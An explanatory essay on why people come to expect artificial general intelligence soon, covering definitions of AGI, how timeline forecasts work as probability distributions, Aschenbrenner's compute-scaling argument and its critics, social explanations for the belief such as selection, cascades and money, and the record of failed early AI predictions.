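# Short AI timelines: why people come to expect AGI soon, and how to test the forecast

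## What does it mean to be "AGI-pilled", and what is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. People disagree about exactly how capable a system must be to qualify, and no system is universally accepted as AGI. The leading AI laboratories treat AGI as their goal, and many of their employees, along with some outside researchers, investors and writers, expect to see it soon. To be "AGI-pilled" is to have become convinced that AGI is coming, usually within a few years, and that one ought to plan for it. Many people who expect AGI soon are afraid of it.

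### The phrase and its uses

The suffix "-pilled" comes from *The Matrix* (1999), in which the hero chooses between a blue pill, which will return him to a comfortable illusion, and a red pill, which will show him the world as it is. Internet subcultures used "red-pilled" to mean having seen through an official story, and the suffix then spread to almost anything a person can convert to. People who call themselves AGI-pilled are still claiming to have noticed something that others have missed, which is a stronger claim than having made a forecast.

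It is unclear who first added the suffix to "AGI", but the term had reached the general press by August 2025. In *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Warzel (2025) explained it as a term for people who believe that machine superintelligence is coming soon. He was mocking them when he wrote that the rational response to such a belief probably involves some mix of building a bunker, quitting your job and joining the cause. Jasmine Sun was more sympathetic to San Francisco's believers in *agi (disambiguation)*. She asked friends to introduce her to the most AGI-pilled person they knew, and concluded that such people share a belief that machines will soon be more cognitively capable than humans. The exact milestone, she found, matters less to them than "a feeling of existential weight". For them, "AGI" is partly a shibboleth, a word that marks who belongs.

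Rinehart (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, uses the phrase in a different sense. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, had described the moment she realised that language models can produce writing that rivals a person's, and Rinehart commented that she had got AGI-pilled. Her realisation was about existing models and did not include a forecast.

Hostile critics reject the term "AGI" as well as "-pilled". Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, describes a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as a dream rather than a technology, and Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, calls AGI a marketing term. This criticism is reasonable when people talk loosely about AGI, but it is much weaker against a dated forecast about a defined milestone, which can be right or wrong regardless of the slang people use.

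### Three pills

In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people by what they take seriously about AI. Someone who has taken the AI pill accepts that current systems can do what they already do. The AGI pill adds that AI will come to do most digital work, most of the time, and that many jobs will disappear and economic growth will speed up. The ASI (artificial superintelligence) pill adds that AI will do nearly everything better than you, within our natural lifetimes. In practice, the last two differ in how much change to daily life people expect. Someone who stops at the AGI pill expects about as much as occurred between 1926 and 2026, which such people, as Mowshowitz describes them, don't consider very much.

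Counting people who take no pill, there are four positions. Mowshowitz, who has taken all three pills, thinks two of the positions are reasonable: stopping at AGI and going on to ASI. He attributes stopping at AGI mostly to a belief in bottlenecks: chips are finite, actions in the world take time, and greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns. He calls that last idea "intelligence denialism", a label that is unfair to the stronger versions of the argument. One commenter on the essay compared intelligence to roundness, since a thing can always get rounder but each gain makes less difference than the one before. Mowshowitz asks people who stop at AGI to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do. This is a good request because it gets them to make a specific claim that can be checked.

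The scheme's criterion of "a lot more of the things" is weak for a term containing the word "general", because someone could meet it while expecting AI never to match people at most jobs. Another commenter pointed out that the scheme also omits the view that AI will be superhuman in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate training data by brute force, but slow to improve at almost everything else.

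The pills also include almost no dates. Only the ASI pill has a deadline, and it is as long as a natural lifetime. Someone can take superintelligence seriously without being able to say when it will arrive. They can consistently believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and that superintelligence is possible and will matter enormously but depends on an invention that nobody has made and nobody can schedule. "How pilled are you?" and "What are your timelines?" are therefore separate questions, though in conversation people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

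### Three claims in one bundle

Much of the talk about short timelines concerns a chain of events more than a single arrival. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, finds that many people in and around AI safety hold three claims together, and he calls the package the "superintelligence perspective":

- *Imminent recursive self-improvement.* Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed up progress dramatically.
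- *Imminent superintelligence.* That process will quickly yield systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- *Imminent transformation.* Superintelligence will remake the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. If AI takes over most AI research but experiments still need more chips than anyone has, or each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may speed up somewhat and then level off, leaving systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Even superintelligence might not transform the economy quickly, because drug trials would still have to wait for patients to respond and someone would still have to build the factories. A later claim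 can also hold when an earlier one fails. Human researchers could reach superintelligence slowly without a feedback loop, and AI well short of superintelligence could transform an economy just by being cheap and widely used.

The three claims together can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. For example, a hypothetical person who gives the first claim a 60% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true should give all three together a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5).

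Williams also separates each claim's direction from its speed and scale, which is probably a more useful distinction. The sceptics he respects, and broadly sides with, don't dispute the direction, but they expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven, and change to be more gradual. He concedes that none of their arguments is decisive. Much of the evidence people offer for short timelines is evidence about direction. For example, a machine-made proof of a famous theorem should sway anyone who thought machines could never do mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040.

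### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different events. The table lists five milestones in common use. OpenAI's wording comes from its charter, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Metaculus is a public forecasting website with two long-running questions on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both a panel of experts and forecasters with strong track records. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder".

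| Milestone | What has to happen | What drives the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | What "most" covers, and whether physical work counts |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a conversational Turing test and a test of common-sense language understanding, does well on the SAT's mathematics section, and learns a hard Atari game from limited play | The weakest of four narrow skills |
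| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers exam questions across many subjects, solves interview-level programming problems, and can assemble a complex model car when fitted to a robot | Probably the robot |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The last occupation to fall |
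| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | One occupation, and one at which AI is unusually good |

The forecast date depends on whether a definition requires AI to do "most" work or "every" job. If it requires every job, the few that are hardest to automate can delay the milestone for years after the economy has felt most of the effect. The automated coder is a much narrower milestone, which an AI company could reach while its systems remained mediocre at law, teaching and management. Metaculus offers something close to a controlled comparison of definitions, because overlapping groups of forecasters on the site predict the dates of both weakly general AI and general AI. They expect general AI several years later.

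Claims that AGI has already arrived show the effect of definitions even more plainly, since anyone can examine the systems in question. The novelist Robin Sloan puts the AGI moment in 2020, when OpenAI researchers described GPT-3, a single language model that in his account beat specialised models on a wide range of linguistic tasks. The post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)* used the average human as its standard and cited, among other results, an SAT score in the 52nd percentile. In mid-2026 the investor Marc Andreessen said that the newest chatbots had quietly crossed the threshold, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026). In September, Monroe reports, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman tied the age of AGI to the release of GPT-6 Astra. Many others think it has not begun. These dates span six years, and hardly any of that gap comes from disagreement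 about what a given model could do.

Definitions of AGI have also changed over time, and Sun sees a movement toward the measurable and the achievable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the term to 1997, while Sun credits it to the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg in 2002. Goertzel's early definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, plus the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. By 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind were grading systems by performance and breadth, and did not require autonomy or real-world impact. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft went further and, as Tech Policy Press recounts, measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be checked, but it depends on prices and competitors as much as on intelligence. There are exceptions to the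 trend, such as the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. But where the definition does become easier to meet, the forecast date for AGI moves earlier even if AI systems have not improved.

Some writers avoid the difficulty by forecasting AI's consequences instead. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition includes systems that lack many human abilities. In a summary from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, because the meaningful effects will depend on how AI spreads over the long term. If they are right, someone could predict the date of AGI correctly and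 still not know when the transformation would happen.

### A timeline is a distribution

A forecaster's "timeline" is a spread of probability over years, and the single year that gets quoted is a summary of it. The two usual summaries are the mode, which is the most likely single year, and the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. They can lie well apart. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027:

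| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 9% | 13% |
| 2029 | 12% | 25% |
| 2030 | 8% | 33% |
| 2031 | 6% | 39% |
| 2032 | 4% | 43% |
| 2033 | 4% | 47% |
| 2034 | 3% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 2% a year | 70% |
| 2045–2100 | 15% in all | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The forecast's most likely year is 2029, but its median is 2034. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail. Progress could stall in many ways, and each adds a little probability to the distant years, while the near years can hold only a limited amount. The same forecaster can therefore name 2029 as the most likely year and still think there's a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it. A scenario written around the most likely year will sound far more confident than its author is.

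Conditions attached to a question also change the summary figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives its median year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Under that assumption, the last 15% in the table drops out, so the halfway point falls at 42.5% on the old scale and the median moves earlier, to 2032. Both medians are valid, but comparing one person's conditional median with another's unconditional one is misleading.

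The forecast also shifts as time passes, even with no other news. If 2029 ends without AGI, the forecaster removes the first three rows and rescales the rest. Those three years without AGI make the median seven years later, moving it from 2034 to 2041. A consistent forecaster whose forecast has a long tail should expect some slippage whenever AGI doesn't arrive in the early years, though a slipping date can also be a sign of bad forecasting.

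### The basic measures

Arguments about these dates constantly refer to four measures. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Williams notes that for certain software tasks, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, so it measures an input to the model rather than the model's ability.

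None of these is a measure of AGI under any definition in the table of milestones. To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster must also judge the level at which a milestone will be reached, for instance how long the time horizon must be before the automated coder arrives. Two forecasters can agree on the trend and still disagree about that level. If one sets it a hundred times higher than the other, the horizon needs about 6.6 more doublings to reach it, which takes a little over two years if it doubles every four months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven.

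## What convinces people that AGI is near?

The best-known attempt to predict a date for AGI from such trends is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It gained a following among investors, researchers and policymakers (The Straits Times, *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, 2026). Other people come to expect AGI soon without extrapolating trends, because they have used coding agents or trust friends who work at AI labs.

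### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, Aschenbrenner counts OOMs of "effective compute", which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses 100 times more computation and improves its methods so that they need only a hundredth as much computation for the same result, effective compute grows 10,000-fold, or by four OOMs. He takes many of his figures from Epoch AI and applies the same method to the years before and after GPT-4.

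| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (no common unit) | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took language models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. He expects another jump of about the same size to take them past people with PhDs, and thinks it could well produce AGI, which he defines as a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He gives no probability, but calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in one place and writes that we are on course for it in another.

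His total is slightly generous. Half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from computation and another half from algorithms add up to four OOMs in four years, but his best guess is five, which is ten times as much. Most of the gap closes if the count runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is nearly five years. Even then, his guess requires physical computation to grow by about three OOMs, a figure he calls only plausible.

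Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One example is letting a model reason step by step before it answers, which he estimated was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that further training, tools and supporting software raised the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 model on its set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which he likened to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be more like several months, and he suspected that fairly small changes in training would let models reason for that long.

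Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that it would be a suspicious coincidence for AGI to arrive in our own decade. He argues that we should be uncertain about how many more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI needs, and not directly about the year. If it is equally likely to need any number from zero to ten OOMs more than GPT-4, then each year in which the industry adds one OOM has a 10% chance of being the year AGI arrives. If growth later falls to a quarter of that pace, each year's chance falls to 2.5%. Aschenbrenner expects such a slowdown after the early 2030s, because spending can't keep multiplying once it is a noticeable share of the economy, and because chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. Someone can therefore be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still think the most likely year is in this decade. The argument assumes that AGI needs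 more effective compute, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks it needs a new idea.

### What the critics said, and what happened

The step from orders of magnitude to school ages is the weakest part of the case. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, called it a leap of faith, because models and students are good at different things. A model can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical high-schooler can't, but it may also invent court cases for a legal brief, which a high-schooler wouldn't. If models and people can't be measured on the same scale, we can't say what "one more jump of the same size" would lead to.

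Kannegieter went further and wrote that language models can't reason. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified a score of 97.5% on the original version of the test. His complaint about the school-age scale doesn't depend on the puzzles, and I know of no good reply to it.

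The other main objection was a shortage of data. Kannegieter expected high-quality public text to run short by about 2028, and Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) added that much of what people know has never been written down, so better algorithms would have nothing to learn it from. Aschenbrenner had conceded "a very real chance things stall out" for lack of data, but he answered that models could learn more from each page, as a student does by working through the problems, and that industry insiders seemed confident. Kannegieter replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on faith that researchers would find a solution.

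Progress had not visibly stalled by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), whose author discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text, rates the growth of effective compute as on track with Aschenbrenner's forecast and investment as ahead of it. It marks one prediction as plainly wrong, that open-source models would fade, because they trail the best proprietary models by only three to six months. Revenue also fell short of the forecast. *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026), for which the AI model Claude did the substantive analysis, compares a predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 with $60 billion on the most generous count.

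AI models came to think for longer, much as Aschenbrenner expected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is two working days, while the AI worker Aschenbrenner described could work alone for weeks, though METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than 16 hours. "AGI by 2027" remains an open question, because in June 2026 nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish without help. Aschenbrenner was mostly right about the inputs, but that doesn't tell us how many OOMs it takes to build an AI researcher.

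### Using coding agents

Watching a coding agent can be more persuasive than any of this. Such an agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects software on its own. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the real software tasks in the SWE-Bench test on its own, and 14–23% when run inside Devin, an early agent. Two years later, Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind, according to the scorecard.

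A programmer who has seen AI models get better at her own work has good evidence of their progress. She picked the task herself, so the developer can't have tuned the model to it, and she knows how long the work would have taken her. She also remembers what last year's model got wrong, so she naturally wonders what next year's will do. The people who build AI are programmers too, so she may also conclude that a model that can do her job might speed up its own improvement.

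Programming is an unusually favourable case, though. A computer can run code and check whether it works, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Kannegieter points out that Aschenbrenner compares language models with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go by playing itself, and cites a talk whose speaker warns that most tasks lack Go's clear measure of success. The people with the most vivid experience of AI progress often see it in programming, one of the occupations where it is fastest, so they learn less about its progress in work such as nursing or diplomacy.

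Surprise can still be informative when someone has committed to a prediction beforehand. In January 2023, after an AI model got a D on an economics midterm he had written, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. Aschenbrenner recounts that GPT-4 got an A two months later, years before the bet's deadline.

### Trusting people who have seen the next model

In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun writes that "What did Ilya see?" is one of the mantras she heard among San Francisco's believers. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Tech Policy Press describes him leading chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The mantra reflects a reasonable argument that laboratory staff use models before the public does and know which experiments worked. If they are more alarmed or excited than everyone else, they may have seen something others haven't.

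In 2024, insiders' access to unreleased models looked like a weak reason to expect AGI soon. Kannegieter quoted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. By October 2026 the gap was clear. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the manuscripts came from the same model behind OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations a month earlier. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Another insider, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, guessed in 2024 that a shortage of data would not block progress, and two years later it had not.

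Insiders' knowledge goes out of date quickly, however. Someone who sees a model six months early is only six months ahead of the public. That helps a lot in forecasting next year but very little in forecasting 2032, because insiders, like everyone else, have to guess about future chips, money and undiscovered ideas. It makes sense to trust them about what the next model can do and to ask for arguments when they forecast further ahead.

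### Who joins and who stays

Belief that AGI is near could be common at the laboratories even if the staff had no private information. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten qualified researchers expects AGI within five years, and that these believers are five times as likely as the others to join a laboratory trying to build it. Believers then make up 36% of the new staff. If a tenth of the believers and a fifth of the doubters leave each year, believers make up 44% of those who remain after three years. The belief is then more than four times as common inside the laboratory as among qualified researchers overall, even though nobody has changed their mind, and a visitor might attribute the difference to secret models.

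One of Sun's friends came to San Francisco to decide whether to leave his finance job for a leading AI lab, and he mused over whether AI would be revolutionary or a normal technology like the internet. In a case like his, what someone believes about AI determines which job they take.

Opinion outside the laboratories does look different. The AI Now Institute reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed nearly 500 AI researchers and found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey, published in March 2025, asked whether this method would work and did not ask when AGI would arrive. Selection could produce such a gap, if believers are more likely to join laboratories and doubters more likely to leave, but so could better information inside the laboratories. Testing these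 explanations would require questioning the same people before and after they joined a laboratory, and finding out why the doubters left. Sun's first-hand account is closer to ethnography than to such a test, since she deliberately sought out the most convinced people her friends knew.

### Ten voices, one source

People also adopt each other's conclusions, which is often sensible but makes agreement hard to interpret. For example, imagine someone who puts the chance that AGI is near at 50%, then hears from ten acquaintances that it is. Each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if AGI is near as if it isn't, so it doubles the odds. The probability rises to about 99.9% if each acquaintance has independent evidence, but only to about 67% if all ten are relying on the same piece.

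| How the ten came to agree | Separate pieces of evidence | Your chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Each weighed their own evidence | 10 | 99.9% |
| One weighed evidence and nine repeated the conclusion | 1 | 67% |
| Two weighed evidence and eight followed them | 2 | 80% |

The bottom row shows what economists call an information cascade, which can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly. The first two people have evidence that AGI is near, and say so. The third has equally strong evidence that it is far off, but she has heard two people conclude the opposite, so she sides with them. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the last eight people's evidence never becomes public. If all eight had evidence that AGI is far off, all ten people would still say it is near, even though their pooled evidence would put the chance of that at about 1.5%.

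*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, notes that the timeline in the scenario *AI 2027* is close to the views of AI laboratory heads and to the combined forecasts on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market. At the time, both sites put the most likely date for AGI around the end of 2027 and the median in 2031. These forecasts may not be independent, because forecasters on the sites can read the laboratory heads' interviews and each other's numbers. The sites' forecasts were also for AGI, while the scenario's was for superhuman coders, as MIRI points out.

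People can also take this suspicion too far. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* complained that people who expect AGI before 2030 were relying on METR's chart of time horizons, and singled out *AI 2027*. Two or so of the scenario's writers replied that their predictions did not rest mainly on the chart. In 2026 the critic added a note saying, "It looks like I was wrong!" Counting the evidence properly requires asking people what convinced them and removing the duplicates.

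### Money and the cost of doubt

The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors funding large models, and that warnings of catastrophe also help because they make the systems seem all-powerful. Companies do have this incentive, but the Institute overstates how soon they say AGI will arrive. It writes that AI firms constantly put AGI months or weeks away, but the same chapter cites industry claims of two years and an estimate of five to ten years from the head of Google DeepMind.

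Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He was raising an investment fund when he published the essay, a fact that both Kannegieter and Nautilus told readers to bear in mind. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies that would gain as AI infrastructure was built. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* (2026), the fund peaked at $45 billion and reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. Days later AI shares fell, its lenders called for cash, and it had to sell nearly all its public shares to a rival. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* (2026) gives lower figures, reporting that the fund fell from about $30 billion to $8 billion during July. By early August the fund was investing again, with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold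 Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026).

Aschenbrenner seems to have meant what he wrote, since he backed it with money. But the fund's returns depended on share prices and borrowing, so neither the gains nor the crash is much evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Profit can't explain everyone's belief, and friendship and status probably matter more for people who own no shares in AI companies. Sun traces the language, timelines and risk scenarios of AI policy to about 50 people in a small, mostly Bay Area subculture. When the same few people are someone's colleagues, friends and funders, doubting the shared forecast can put those relationships at risk. Doubters may therefore keep quiet, and the others then overestimate how much the group agrees.

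### Conspiracy theory, myth and hype

Will Douglas Heaven's essay in *MIT Technology Review* is the best-known statement of the critics' case. After more than a decade of reporting on AI, Heaven came to think that AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He quotes Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh. She says that every era has its promised future, but that computers and the internet existed when people were promoting them, and AGI doesn't. The essay also quotes Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, who sees "forms of magical thinking" in the popular imagination around AGI. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reproduces his remark.

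The comparison fits some of the culture, such as the chanting and the sense of being among the few who can see, but it fits dated forecasts badly because readers can check them against events. They have been doing so with Aschenbrenner's growth rates and predicted year since 2024. If believers keep moving the date without explaining what they got wrong, the comparison will become stronger.

The AI Now Institute's complaint about "mythology" is mainly about politics. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI by arguing that people weren't going to organise themselves to solve climate change anyway. That is a good objection to using AGI as an excuse, but it would apply equally if AGI were two years away.

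Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that people who feared AI wanted to slow the industry down, but gave it free publicity by insisting that AGI was close. He says they also helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to national survival. If he is right, commercial interest is a poor explanation for their belief, since the belief worked against what they wanted. Marcus also gives technical reasons for doubt. In an unpublished draft from the summer of 2025, he listed invented facts, illegal chess moves and weak causal reasoning among the problems without a principled solution, and thought it absurd to expect all of them to be solved within three years. This claim is about AI rather than the people who expect AGI soon, so it can be tested by whether the problems are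 solved in that time.

### What a social explanation leaves untouched

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Someone who expects AGI soon because all his friends do may still be right. Selection, cascades and incentives are good reasons to give less weight to how many people hold a belief or how confident they are, but they have no bearing on whether effective compute grew tenfold last year. Williams, who is broadly sceptical of short timelines, warns against dismissing the believers as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed in scandal. He points out that the AI companies have built a technology that verifiably works in many fields, and that many people outside the companies hold the same views, including pioneers of AI research and people with impressive forecasting records.

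Disbelief has social causes too. Sun thinks many technology critics are so afraid of "critihype" (criticism that inflates its target's powers) that they have stopped examining what AI might do. Academic researchers can also have built their careers on methods that scaling would make obsolete, and well-known sceptics, like well-known believers, have reputations to protect. Experts who share a doubt can reinforce it in each other. When a group of researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, a colleague told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models. The best models solved about 5% of the problems at the time and 50% a year later.

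## How did earlier predictions of imminent AI turn out?

The founders of AI research repeatedly predicted that machines would match people within ten or twenty years, and all of those predictions were wrong. Sceptics often cite this record against short timelines. It is a good reason for caution, but the famous quotations make early researchers look more uniformly optimistic than they were.

### The founders' predictions

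The field takes its name from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). McCarthy and colleagues asked for a "2 month, 10 man study" of how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the right scientists spent a summer on them. This was more modest than the proposal's reputation, since it promised progress on at least one problem rather than a thinking machine by the end of the summer. The results still disappointed John McCarthy, who said fifty years later that AI had been harder than the group thought, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a review of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. The proposal treated talent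 and time as the main constraints, when nobody yet knew what ideas the problems required.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made bolder predictions. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, which never happened. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, 40 years after the talk.

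Simon had some evidence. He had helped to write a program that found proofs in logic, and another program played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned his audience that such examples were "still very few", but he thought research was moving fast enough to justify the dates. However, success on small problems did not carry over to large ones. If a program has ten options at each step, looking three steps ahead means checking 1,000 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion. Methods that worked on short proofs could therefore fail completely on long ones.

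Simon never retracted the predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

Simon's other famous line, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", is often dated to 1965, but it comes from a 1960 book. Muehlhauser doubts that it was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This context softens the claim about jobs more than the claim about capability, which was plainly wrong in 1980. Simon had again assumed that methods for well-defined problems would extend to poorly defined ones.

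Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". As evidence, he listed separate programs that played games, handled abstract mathematics or dealt with ordinary sentences. He treated them as parts of a single intelligence being built, but none of them could do what the others did, and nobody knew how to combine them.

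An even more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky probably isn't his, so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and imagined it exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of the researchers he had interviewed said that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

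In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design its own successors would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

### How typical were the optimists?

The best evidence on ordinary researchers comes from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Simon and Minsky's optimism was a minority view by then, though disappointment may already have lowered expectations since the 1960s.

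It is easy to find quotations from the period that suggest either optimism or scepticism about AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as saying in 1961 that he expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser treats Shannon as a sceptic because he said at a panel discussion that same year that pattern recognition and language translation might need a different type of computer. At that discussion John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked Minsky how long his "nice bets" would take to pay off, and whether he would live that long.

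The second boom, in the early 1980s, is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than it looks. Companies were buying "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and the boom collapsed when those systems proved brittle. Mitchell describes it as part of a repeating cycle in which an "AI spring" of high hopes gives way to an "AI winter" of lost funding. But Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mostly about commercial products for narrow jobs, and one collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. So the history includes at least two funding collapses, but only one clear wave of prominent researchers predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades.

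### Why one success misleads

During the first wave of predictions, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI programs of the day in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He later wrote about the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the assumption that all AI research lies on one line leading to human intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the 1965 report but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, so his argument has little bearing on systems that learn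 from data.

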